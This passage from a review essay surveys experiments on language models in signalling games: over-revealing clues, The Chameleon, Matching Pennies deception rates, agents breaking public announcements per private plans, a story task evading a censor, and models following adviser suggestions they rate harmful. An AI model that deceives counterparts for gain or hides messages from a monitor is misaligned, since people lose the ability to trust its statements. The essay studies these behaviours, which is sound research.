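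It is less clear that the newer models worked out the equilibrium. To check, the researchers gave them a number of intervals that no equilibrium could have. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false hint and named a true equilibrium interval in 9% to 35% of messages. GPT-5.5 did so in at most 2%, instead producing labels such as "Interval 9". It may have been dividing the scale into the number of pieces the prompt asked for. The equilibrium formula is also a textbook result, so any of these models could have learned it in training.

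### Honesty, habit or misunderstanding

Misunderstanding can explain only some of the over-revelation. Llama 3.3 passed 1 of the 15 comprehension tests, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed all 15 and the newer reasoning models passed 41 of 45, yet none of them adopted the equilibrium without a hint.

Honesty is a more appealing explanation, but it doesn't fit the messages well. An honest sender could say "at least a quarter", which is true and vague. The models instead gave precise numbers that were false, if we read them as statements of the fact. (A bare "0.42" is ambiguous. It could also be the action that the sender is recommending, in which case it is a candid request.)

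One prompt also told the model to maximise its own payoff, while another told it that accurate and honest communication was important. An honest sender should have responded to this difference, but the models revealed almost the same amount under both prompts. A strong aversion to lying might persist despite one sentence encouraging selfishness, so this result doesn't rule out honesty, but it doesn't support it either.

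Habit can explain the precision. Developers train these models to give helpful, specific answers, and the prompt contains the exact number. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) reviews experiments in which human senders also revealed more than the equilibrium predicts, even in games played once, and receivers trusted them too much. Models may have learned this tendency from human writing.

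Habit alone would have led the models to state the plain fact, but they added an amount that tracked their bias, so they must have made some use of what the prompt told them about their goal. All three prompts stated that goal, as a payoff formula or in words, which may be why telling models to maximise their payoff changed so little. They were already exaggerating by the amount that works best on a trusting receiver. The more capable models therefore most likely combine a habit of precision with one step of self-interested reasoning, but don't go on to consider how the receiver would respond to exaggeration.

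### Clues for some listeners

*Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026) introduces several games in which nobody needs to lie and revealing too much is clearly a mistake. In one, Visual Allusions, which follows the rules of the board game Dixit, four language models hold cards with surreal pictures. The storyteller secretly picks one of its cards and writes a clue. Each of the other players adds a card that might fit the clue, and they then vote on which card was the storyteller's. The storyteller scores 3 points if some but not all of them guess correctly. If all or none do, it scores nothing and the others get 2 points each.

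The storytellers were usually too clear:

| Storyteller | Everyone guessed | Some guessed | Nobody guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 40% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 38% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 26% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 23% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 75% | 24% | 1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 76% | 23% | 2% |

For a card showing a dragon with several heads, GPT-5 offered the clue "Too many heads of department". The pun is decent, but it identifies the card to anyone who can see the picture.

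A storyteller doesn't need to know which listener will understand. If each of the three listeners independently had a 50% chance of understanding the clue, one or two of them would understand it 75% of the time, twice the rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models only had to give vaguer clues, and their prompt included an instruction that clues should not be too obvious. Gemma 3, the only model in the table that didn't reason before answering, did slightly better than the rest, perhaps because it was subtler or just less accurate.

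In practice the listeners' guesses are not independent, because language models tend to give similar answers. When the only listeners were two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, both guessed correctly more than 90% of the time. Giving storytellers a memory of the last three rounds reduced this rate from 92% to 76% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the storyteller and from 91% to 81% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the rate barely changed with GPT-5.

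Ahuja and colleagues also gave two copies of the same model ten short stories that their opponents had not seen. In the prompt, they told each copy who its partner was and suggested referring to the stories. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, this cut the share of over-obvious clues by 30% to 50%. In one game, Gemini chose a card showing a turkey and alluded to a Thanksgiving dinner in one of the stories, which only its partner recognised. The storytellers still earned only about half the points available. They often referred to a story in words that also described the picture, so the opponents could guess the card without knowing the story.

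Models rarely noticed shared knowledge that nobody had told them about. In another version, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had the same stories but no announcement, and could look back at three rounds of clues and votes.

| Storyteller | Told of the shared stories? | Clues that used a story | Reasoning that showed awareness of sharing | Storytelling points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 96% | 96% | 5.4 |
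| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 83% | 5% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 93% | 91% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 | No | 20% | 10% | 1.2 |

Gemini did just as well without the announcement, apparently because it tended to use the stories anyway, not because it had inferred that GPT-5 would recognise them. GPT-5 mostly stopped using the stories and scored far fewer points. However, this version's prompt also warned that the stories were niche and that the other players might not recognise them. A model that followed this warning had less reason to try a story, and so would get less evidence that others recognised it. The test also relied on the models' written reasoning, which may not fully reflect how they chose their clues, and GPT-5 provided only a summary of its reasoning.

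In the hardest game, a model must write stories about a banned topic that a critic will recognise and a censor will miss. GPT-5 did best, averaging 2.2 successes in ten attempts. An author who wrote only about the approved topic still averaged 0.4 successes, because the critic sometimes found dissent where there was none. All of GPT-5's successes came when it wrote dry official manuals instead of stories, and the critic took them for satire.

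### Hiding a word from one player

Concealment is harder when the sender doesn't know who the opponent is. Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* with a party game called The Chameleon. Four players see a list of 16 words. Three of them also know which word is the secret one, but the fourth, the chameleon, doesn't. Only the chameleon knows who the chameleon is. Each player in turn says one word, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. If they pick correctly, the chameleon gets one guess at the secret word. The three informed players win only if they catch the chameleon and that guess is wrong.

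An informed player therefore has to prove to its allies that it knows the secret without telling the chameleon what it is. Here are the results of 100 games for each model, all with GPT-5 as the chameleon:

| Informed players | Caught the chameleon | Caught chameleon then guessed the secret | Informed players won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45% | 93% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 98% | 1% |
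| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 83% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 91% | 2% |

GPT-5 was the best at catching the chameleon but never won a game. Players who said the same meaningless word every time and always voted for the first speaker would win 23% of the time. The first speaker is the chameleon in one game out of four, and a chameleon who has to guess the secret blindly is wrong 15 times out of 16.

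That comparison is a little unfair, since the players would have to agree on the vote beforehand and the language models could not. But the models lost because their clues gave away the secret, not because they voted badly. A caught chameleon guessed the secret at least 82% of the time against these models, compared with about 6% if it had no clues.

Players who agree on a code beforehand can show each other that they know the secret while still concealing which word it is. Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in the longer technical report of the same title, describe a code in which each message stands for a smaller set of words than the one before. With 15 possible secrets, the first player names 12 words that include the secret, the second narrows these to nine, the third to six, and the fourth to three. A chameleon doesn't know which words are safe to drop. If it speaks second, it has a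 one in four chance of dropping the secret and exposing itself, after which the informed players say nothing more. By the researchers' formula, informed players using this code win at least a third of four-player games.

The language models gave away far more than this. When the researchers showed GPT-4.1 only the first informed player's word, it guessed the secret about 85% of the time, compared with about 95% when it saw all three words. Later players' words revealed less when shown by themselves, so the models may have become more careful once another player had given the secret away.

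Telling the models to be cryptic didn't help much. When Qwen3 played against itself, the caught chameleon's success rate fell from 71% to 68%. For Llama 3.1 it fell further, from 86% to 68%, but the informed players also became worse at recognising one another and won only one more game in 100.

The researchers had more success when they changed the models' internal activity directly. They recorded the activity while a model followed instructions to reveal more or to reveal less, found a direction in which the two cases differed, and shifted the activity along that direction as the model chose its word. Caught chameleons then guessed the secret 48% of the time against Llama and 56% against Qwen3. The informed players' win rates rose to 11% and 18%, still below the 23% for saying nothing useful.

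So the models can produce more guarded clues than they normally do even when asked. Without instructions, Llama's internal activity was around the middle of the range from cryptic to revealing. Karabag and colleagues suggest that the models think they are striking a balance and underestimate how much others can infer. This is plausible and would also explain the overly obvious clues in Visual Allusions, but a position on that scale doesn't measure what a model believes about its listeners.

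Language models seem to be worse than people at conveying a secret to an ally while hiding it from an adversary. *SNEAK* (2026) tests models on a task in which a message has to help an ally identify a secret without helping an adversary, called the chameleon. Several models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout, informed the ally almost perfectly but leaked a lot to the chameleon. People also informed the ally well, and leaked substantially less.

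These games are evidence against honesty as a general explanation for why models reveal too much. A vague clue isn't a lie, so a perfectly honest model could have played the games well.

### When models mislead

*Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) found that some models sent false messages when doing so benefited them. Each model secretly chose option A or B, then sent a message to its opponent, who chose next. The basic prompt did not mention lying. A trial counted as deceptive if the message indicated the option the model had not chosen.

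The main game was Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so an opponent who knows the model's choice will beat it. For comparison, the researchers used Stag Hunt, in which both players do best by coordinating, and a game in which every payoff was zero. They also ran Matching Pennies with the opponent choosing first, so that lying could achieve nothing, and with a reminder that lying is morally wrong. Each figure is the share of 144 trials in which the model misled its opponent.

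| Model | Matching Pennies | Stag Hunt | All payoffs zero | Opponent had already chosen | Moral reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 5% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5% | 8% | 6% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16% | 13% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 22% | 6% | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 28% | 22% | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28% | 24% | 3% | 3% | 10% |
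| Llama 3 70B | 49% | 42% | 22% | 17% | 40% |

The five models in the lower rows misled significantly more often when a lie could help them than when the payoffs were zero or the opponent had already chosen. This is good evidence that the falsehoods weren't just random mistakes. The moral reminder eliminated the falsehoods for GPT-4 Turbo but made little difference to Llama 3. The model saw the reminder when it chose its option, before it wrote the message, so the reminder may have changed the choice rather than the willingness to lie about it.

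Taylor and Bergen also report that models with better reasoning tended to deceive more, though they call the evidence weak. They compared scores on a mathematics test with how much more each model deceived when deception would benefit it. Only one of three correlations was significant (0.81, for Matching Pennies compared with Stag Hunt), and it is based on seven models. Without Claude 3 Opus, it falls to about 0.62, which could easily be due to chance. The simple correlation between mathematics scores and deception in Matching Pennies is about 0.54, which is also not significant.

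When asked to reason step by step before choosing, some models deceived more often and others less. The deception rate rose from 49% to 61% for Llama 3, but fell from 22% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 28% to 19% for Claude 3 Sonnet.

Wording mattered at least as much. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. When the researchers renamed the options from A and B to "cooperate" and "defect" without changing the payoffs, the share of trials in which Claude 3 Opus misled its opponent rose from 30% to 71%, and GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 27% to 63%. Mixtral's fell from 13% to 3%. The models may have associated the familiar names with the many texts about this game in which players promise to cooperate and then defect.

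### The same models in different games

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) reports results for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Groups of five copies of one model played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then acted.

How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never did in a game where everyone's reward depends on the least effort that anyone makes, but did 62% of the time in one where somebody has to volunteer to bear a cost. GPT-5.2 ranged from 15% to 97%, and Llama 4 from 10% to 99%. In the games with the highest rates, over 90% of the broken announcements were already in the private plan. (The protocol asked for the intended action and the planned announcement as separate items,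 which may itself have suggested that they could differ.)

Agents sometimes break their announcements without trying to exploit anyone. In one game, five diners split a bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one 97% of the time. Llama 4 agents announced the expensive meal but ordered the cheap one, which left all five better off. When nearly every agent makes the same announcement and then the same choice, the announcements carry almost no information, true or false, so these senders were close to babbling.

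Some models changed their behaviour with experience. In the same game, every Claude agent broke its word in the first round, but only 6% did in the second, and the rate stayed between 12% and 28% in later rounds. Single-round scores, like those of Hasani Balyani and colleagues or Taylor and Bergen, could therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves after seeing the results of its messages.

### Honest senders and deceptive ones

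The senders in the roofer's game seem too honest, while those in Matching Pennies deceive. Much of this contrast comes from the measures used, since Hasani Balyani and colleagues measured how much a receiver could learn, while Taylor and Bergen counted false statements. A sender that always adds its bias makes a literally false statement every time but still reveals nearly everything. A sender that always named the wrong option in Matching Pennies would have a deception rate of 100%, but an opponent who noticed the pattern could beat it every time.

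The models in Matching Pennies may even have revealed too much about their choices. In equilibrium, the message is unrelated to the choice, so half of all messages that name an option would be false. Llama 3's deception rate of 49% fits this prediction if it always named an option. The other models misled less often, but the non-deceptive trials include both truthful messages and messages that named no option, such as a wish of good luck. We therefore can't infer from the deception rate how much an opponent could have learned.

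The experiments also differ in how much the players' interests conflicted. In the roofer's game their interests were close, with biases of at most 0.12, whereas in Matching Pennies they were exactly opposed. The results of Shi and colleagues suggest that payoffs matter a great deal, since Llama 4 mostly did what it had said it would do in one game and almost never did in another. But those two games also have different stories and rules, so the results don't isolate the effect of conflicting interests.

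A sender's behaviour can also depend on its prompt. Taylor and Bergen told models twice in the prompt to earn points for themselves, and did not test a version without this instruction. Hasani Balyani and colleagues varied such an instruction and found almost no effect, but every version of their prompt gave the models a goal of their own, as a formula or in words. Stronger instructions can have a large effect. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (November 2026), agents exchanged messages before choosing whether to cooperate. Agents with a deceptive persona broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, compared with 1.1% for those with a neutral persona and none for those with a benevolent persona.

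The difference in models is the hardest to assess, because the two experiments had no models in common. The senders in the roofer's game were mostly newer, and their developers may have trained them differently. But these studies don't show that newer models are more honest, since GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 often broke their word in some games.

Much of the evidence from both experiments fits a simple rule that the sender chooses the message that would work best on a listener who believed it. In the roofer's game, that means adding the bias. In Matching Pennies, it means naming the wrong option, but only while the sender can still fool the opponent. The rule doesn't explain why Llama 3 misled opponents in 22% of trials where every payoff was zero, why models misled so often in Stag Hunt, or why changing the names of the options more than doubled some models' deception rates.

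A better test would have the same models play the roofer's game with biases above 0.25, where in theory communication should stop, and with a receiver that visibly corrects for exaggeration. A sender that kept adding exactly its bias would probably be following a habit, while one that exaggerated more as the receiver subtracted more would be reasoning about the receiver. An honest sender would report the truth throughout, even as its losses grew.

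## How language models infer a sender's motives

The owner in the roofing example knows how much extra work the roofer wants and can correct for it, but people taking advice often don't know what the adviser wants. A recommendation might come from a disinterested expert or from someone on commission, so the listener has to treat it as evidence about both the adviser and the product.

### An adviser who may be a seller

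Suppose a product is good with probability 0.5, and the adviser knows whether it is. With probability 0.7 the adviser is honest, and says "buy" for a good product and "don't buy" for a bad one. Otherwise the adviser is a seller who always says "buy". There are four possibilities:

| Adviser | Product | Probability | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Good | 0.35 | "Buy" |
| Honest | Bad | 0.35 | "Don't buy" |
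| Seller | Good | 0.15 | "Buy" |
| Seller | Bad | 0.15 | "Buy" |

The receiver hears "buy" with probability 0.65, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{buy})=\frac{0.35+0.15}{0.65}\approx 77\%,\qquad P(\text{honest}\mid\text{buy})=\frac{0.35}{0.65}\approx 54\%$$

The receiver should therefore update its beliefs about both the product and the adviser. After "buy", it should raise the probability that the product is good from 50% to 77% and lower the probability that the adviser is honest from 70% to 54%. "Don't buy" proves that the adviser is honest, because a seller would never say it, and therefore that the product is bad.

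Because the receiver can't rule out that the sender is a seller, an honest adviser that is certain the product is good can't raise the receiver's belief above 77%. In *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, Morgan and Stocken (2003) found that any uncertainty about a financial analyst's incentives makes full revelation impossible. Under certain conditions, analysts who share the investor's interests can credibly convey bad news but not good news.

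The example has the same asymmetry. "Buy" moves the belief about the product by 27 points, while "don't buy" moves it by 50. If only 40% of advisers were honest, "buy" would move it by about 13 points and "don't buy" would still move it by 50. In *Credibility and Cheap Talk of Securities Analysts*, Blanes i Vidal (2003) derived the same pattern for investors. They should react more to bad news than to good, especially when they suspect bias. A large database of earnings forecasts supported both predictions.

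### When the seller plays for trust

All these figures are based on the assumption that sellers always say "buy", but a seller who expects to meet the receiver again may do better by sometimes telling the truth. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses how someone whose motives are uncertain can build a reputation through reliable behaviour, and when they benefit from exploiting it.

A two-sale version of the example, based on the model in Morris (2001), *Political Correctness*, shows when a seller has an incentive to tell the truth. Suppose the receiver spends an amount equal to the probability that the product is good. The receiver later learns whether it was good, then asks the same adviser about another product. A seller with a bad product who says "buy" earns 0.77 now, but the receiver then knows that the adviser is a seller and ignores the next recommendation, so the seller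 earns only 0.5 on the second sale. A seller who says "don't buy" earns nothing now but appears honest and earns 1 on the second sale. The seller therefore does better by telling the truth if the second sale matters more than about 1.5 times as much as the first.

A receiver who expects such behaviour should draw different conclusions from the same words:

| Assumed policies | Product good after "buy" | Adviser honest after "buy" | Product good after "don't buy" | Adviser honest after "don't buy" |
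|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller always says "buy" | 77% | 54% | 0% | 100% |
| Seller warns against 40% of bad products | 85% | 59% | 0% | 85% |
| Seller says "don't buy" 20% of the time at random | 80% | 59% | 7% | 85% |
| Seller always says "buy"; honest adviser warns against 20% of good products | 74% | 48% | 17% | 100% |

In the two middle rows, the seller says "don't buy" equally often, so the receiver reaches the same belief about honesty. The receiver's beliefs about the product differ because the seller's warnings are always true in one row and random in the other.

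A receiver that is wrong about the seller's policy can trust the seller too much. If dishonest sellers warn against 40% of bad products but the receiver thinks they always say "buy", it will take a single warning as proof of honesty, when the probability that the seller is honest is 85%. It will then believe the next "buy" completely. If that is the last sale, a dishonest seller has no more reason to give warnings, and the product is good with probability only 87%.

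Morris explains why an honest adviser might adopt the seemingly perverse policy in the last row. Suppose honest advisers judge products correctly only 90% of the time. If an adviser says "buy" and the product turns out to be good, the receiver's belief that the adviser is honest still falls slightly, from 70% to 68%, because sellers say "buy" more often. If the adviser says "don't buy", the belief rises to 100%, even if the advice was wrong. An honest adviser who wants the receiver to listen in future therefore has a reason to warn against a good product. Morris proves that if reputation matters enough to the honest adviser, babbling is the only equilibrium.

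### Discounting a recommendation

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether models discount advice from people with something to gain. Their benchmark was a model of a rational listener that Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024) introduced in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*. It supposes that the speaker cares about a mixture of two rewards:

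$$R=h\,R_{\text{listener}}+(1-h)\,R_{\text{speaker}}$$

$h$ is the speaker's benevolence. The honest adviser has $h=1$, the seller has $h=0$, and most people are in between. The speaker favours messages that would lead a trusting listener to actions with a high $R$. The vigilant listener reasons backwards from the message, considering what the speaker stood to gain and how benevolent the speaker probably is.

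The simplest experiment tested whether models treat advice differently from information that nobody meant them to see. Two copies of a model estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in an image. The second copy had a harder image with the same answer, and could revise its estimate after seeing a number from the first. The prompt described this number either as advice or as the first player's own answer, secretly observed. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both moved further towards observed answers than towards advice, as people do. They also moved further when the payoffs rewarded cooperation rather than competition. But step-by-step reasoning made them rely more on the other player's number in every condition. In three of four cases they moved more than 60% of the way to that number, while people moved about 34% of the way for advice and 37% for observed answers.

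In the next experiment, someone recommended an option in finance, real estate or medicine. The speaker was one of four characters, ranging from a stranger to a lover, and stood to gain one of four amounts, from nothing to $1,000. The researchers asked each model how good the option was, how much it trusted each character and how attractive each incentive was. They then calculated what a rational listener with the same views of the characters and incentives would conclude.

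| Model | Correlation with rational listener | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The three reasoning models, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did worse than the other large models. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the rational listener was 0.79 when the recommendation was addressed to the model itself, and −0.14 when the model was helping a user who had received one. All these models are old, so the table is weak evidence about current ones.

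A high correlation with the rational listener shows that a model's judgements are consistent with one another, but not that they are good. A model that trusted strangers more than friends could still score well, because the benchmark takes its trust ratings from the model itself. Correlation also doesn't measure the overall size of belief changes, so a receiver that discounted every biased recommendation by only half the proper amount could still score 1.

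The models' inferences were mostly no longer consistent with those of a rational listener when the messages were real advertisements. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. Across 12 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between the models' inferences and the rational listener's averaged 0.06 and never exceeded 0.19. Adding one sentence that told the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the average to 0.18, and the improvement was significant in eight of the combinations.

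The researchers attribute part of the drop to distracting detail, since the correlations were generally higher for short transcripts than for long ones. Six of the 24 figures in that comparison are zero to 14 decimal places, which suggests that the rational listener's predictions, or the model's answers, were identical for every advert in the group. The experiment's design probably contributed to the drop too. In the earlier experiment, 16 very different speakers appeared in one conversation, so a model could compare them. In the YouTube experiment, the model judged each channel in a separate conversation, and every channel was promoting a sponsor, so motives varied less and a correlation was harder to detect.

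### Following advice that the model rates as harmful

While Wu and colleagues asked models for opinions, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, studied what models do with advice when the adviser's goal is hidden. They built 24 tasks from real websites, listings and software vulnerabilities. An agent had to find a safe download for a video game among sites that carried viruses, pick the best of several online listings while avoiding scams, or choose which of four code changes would fix a security flaw.

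At every step, an adviser, GPT-5, sent the agent a suggestion. The adviser was given the correct answer and told either to help the agent or to steer it away from that answer. The agents were Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. Without advice, they solved about 71% of the tasks on average. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and harmful advice lowered it to 31%.

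Across models and tasks, success without advice did not significantly predict success under harmful advice. For example, harmful advice lowered Claude Opus 4.8's success by 75 percentage points when it navigated websites, but by only 10 when it chose code.

The researchers then asked the agents to rate the advised action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). Helpful advice averaged 0.54 and harmful advice −0.47. The agents could usually tell that the advice was bad, but they followed it anyway. Robinson and colleagues attribute this to naive trust, which they suggest may come from training models to satisfy users.

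The averages could also result from an agent rejecting most of the harmful suggestions it rates as harmful and following the ones it mistakenly rates as good. Comparing the rating and the action in each case would show whether this happened. An agent can also give a suggested action a low rating without inferring a bad motive, because a well-meaning adviser can be wrong.

### A harness that learns whom to trust

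To use these ratings, Robinson and colleagues built what they call a vigilance harness, a program that decides whether the agent should take the advice. One query extracts the advised action. Another rates that action without seeing the adviser's arguments, and a third chooses an action as if there were no adviser. The harness keeps a trust score $r$ for the adviser, starting at 0.5, and updates it with each rating $v$:

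$$r_{\text{new}}=r+\frac{|v|}{2}\left(\frac{(1+v)\,r}{(1+v)\,r+(1-v)(1-r)}-r\right)$$

The fraction is Bayes' rule, with $v$ as the evidence of good intentions. If the advised action differs from the agent's own choice, the harness takes the advice only when $r$ exceeds the agent's estimated success rate without advice.

The researchers also tried a simpler remedy, a warning in the prompt that the advice might be manipulative. These are the approximate success rates:

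| | Helpful adviser | Harmful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 91% | 31% |
| Warning in the prompt | 76% | 49% |
| Harness | 74% | 67% |

Most of the benefit of good advice is lost with the harness, although the abstract describes it as retained. Both figures in the last row are close to the 71% that agents achieved with no adviser, so the harness works largely by ignoring the advice.

Under the trust formula, one helpful suggestion with the average rating of 0.54 raises the trust score only from 0.50 to 0.57, so an agent that succeeds 70% of the time by itself would reject the suggestion. In a task with a single decision, such an agent would need to rate the suggestion at about 0.9 before accepting it over its own choice.

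In longer tasks the harness has the weakness that Sobel's theory would predict. After five helpful suggestions, each with the average rating, the trust score reaches 0.79. A harmful suggestion rated at −0.47 then lowers it only to 0.74, so the agent would still take advice that the harness had just rated as harmful. These figures come from the printed formula, not from an experiment. A simple fix would be to reject any action with a negative rating, however much trust the adviser had earned.

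### Intents that models represent but don't use

A receiver's internal activity, as well as its answers, can provide evidence of what it has inferred. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked for the sender's intent in the internal activity of six open models and compared the results with the models' replies. The senders had nothing to hide, so the test concerned the purpose of an utterance rather than a private goal.

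In each message, the sender shared something they had made, such as a birdhouse, and wanted either recognition or criticism. The two versions ended with the same words and differed only in an earlier clause, such as "I'm proud of this one" or a request to be blunt. Kwon trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, to tell the two intents apart just before the model replied. On phrasings it had not seen in training, the probe was always right in all six models. A classifier that used only the words did no better than chance.

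Sometimes the message only implied the intent. A birthday present for the sender's mother suggested a wish for recognition, and a portfolio entry suggested a wish for criticism. The probe was still right 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for the words alone.

The replies were less reliable. When the sender wanted recognition, two small Qwen models and Llama 3.1 8B gave it only 57% to 65% of the time, and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. The other three models gave recognition 82% to 93% of the time. Kwon then shifted the internal activity of the three weaker models towards recognition as they wrote, and their rates rose to between 85% and 98%.

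The shift matters because a probe can find information that a model never uses. But the shift doesn't quite prove that the models inferred the right intent and failed to act on it. In the model that Kwon studied most closely, Kwon searched for a layer where the shift changed the replies. The direction that worked came from a later layer than the one where the probe detected the intent best. At full strength, the shift could also make a model ignore an explicit request for criticism, so part of its effect may be a general push towards praise. However, Kwon found that the direction had little in common with the one for offering feedback.

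*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes using probes on language models playing The Chameleon to look for beliefs about the secret word and about which player has the hidden role of chameleon. A player with an accurate internal belief can still vote for the wrong person, and someone who saw only the votes would conclude that the player had no idea.

### Kinder motives than people see

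Models can also start from different assumptions about human nature than people do. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) used a story about a doctor who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never happened. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or the press. Two earlier studies had asked a total of 867 people to rate the doctor's motives on a six-point scale, and Wu and Shi asked Google's Gemma 4 12B the same questions.

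When the doctor reported the fraud, Gemma rated concern for others about one point higher than people did (0.87 to 1.16 points, depending on whom the doctor told). It rated self-interest about one point lower and the wish to harm the colleague 0.47 to 0.97 points lower. Four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, differed from people in the same directions on these three motives, though sometimes by only a tenth of a point.

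The gap was wider when Gemma could answer freely. In a similar story about an insurance employee, 8.5% to 16.3% of people's explanations mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, compared with 0% to 1% of Gemma's. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, 55% to 93% of Gemma's explanations mentioned that wish. So Gemma could attribute malice, but rarely did unless the story gave an explicit reason for it.

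Wu and Shi used probes to test whether Gemma's internal activity represented worse motives than its ratings indicated. The table compares the two for the case where the doctor went to the authorities. Internal activity is scaled so that 1 is the level for short texts that state the motive outright and 0 is the level for texts that state an opposing motive.

| Motive | Internal reading | Expressed rating |
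|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wish to harm the colleague | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Gemma expressed much more virtue than the probes detected internally. For the two selfish or hostile motives, the internal reading and the rating were both low, so the researchers conclude that the model wasn't suppressing anything. The evidence is weaker for the wish to harm than for self-interest. Its estimated gap of −0.15 is at the lower end of the 95% interval (−0.15 to 0.06), so some suppression remains possible.

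A receiver that overestimates how many advisers are honest will trust their advice too much. In the product example, if the receiver thought 90% of advisers were honest when only 70% were, "buy" would raise its belief that the product is good to 91% instead of 77%. But it is unclear whether models would be equally charitable towards sellers. Gemma was not kind to everyone in the story, and rated the doctor who kept quiet lower than people did on every motive, good and bad. There is also no correct answer about a fictional doctor's motives, and people may be too cynical about whistleblowers.

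### What the receiver notices

The receiver in the adviser example can receive only two possible messages, but an email has many features that could reveal a motive, and a receiver may overlook some of them. Zhu (2026), in *LLM Semantic Signaling Game and Mechanism Design*, models this as a signalling game. The sender chooses a semantic control, such as an instruction to sound urgent, and a language model writes the message, with some randomness. The receiver scores the message using only the features it is aware of.

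Zhu treats this awareness as the receiver's type. A receiver who never checks the sender's address can't use a suspicious address as evidence, however obvious it would be to others, and Zhu calls such gaps systematic blindness. The scores approximately follow a bell curve, so the receiver can decide by comparing how likely a score $s$ is from each kind of sender. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, it should treat the message as phishing when

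$$\frac{p(s\mid\text{phishing})}{p(s\mid\text{honest})}>\frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{phishing})}$$

Suppose phishing and honest emails are equally common, and the means of four independent features each differ between them by one standard deviation. A receiver that notices none of the features classifies 50% of emails correctly, even with perfect reasoning. Noticing one raises its accuracy to 69%, and noticing all four raises it to 84%.

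These percentages would hold only while the sender's behavior stayed the same. A sender who learned that receivers look for urgency could use a calm tone and leave the suspicious address unchanged. The receiver's rule would then be based on a policy the sender no longer follows. Zhu therefore looks for equilibria instead of training a detector on past messages.

*Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) describes the receiver less explicitly, defining its policy as the probabilities that a language model gives to each action after reading the message and its prompt. These probabilities reflect the effect of any features the model missed, but don't identify those features.

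Zhu also considers how a designer could change the game by making receivers aware of more features, penalising deceptive controls or changing the mix of receivers. Changing the mix is meant to produce an equilibrium in which every sender does best by behaving harmlessly. In Zhu's numerical experiments, greater awareness and guardrails that were harder to get around both reduced successful phishing.

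The prompts in the earlier experiments are simple attempts to raise awareness. Telling models to consider a YouTube channel's incentives improved their consistency without giving them any new facts. Robinson and colleagues' warning also helped, by 28 percentage points with websites and 25 with listings, but by less than one point with code. Perhaps a general warning is enough when the receiver knows what a scam looks like, but helps little when the deception is in the details of a program.

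### Telling the failures apart

A receiver that buys a bad product on a seller's word may have failed to consider that the adviser could be a seller. It may have suspected this and bought anyway. Or it may have considered the possibility but been wrong about how sellers talk. These failures need different tests:

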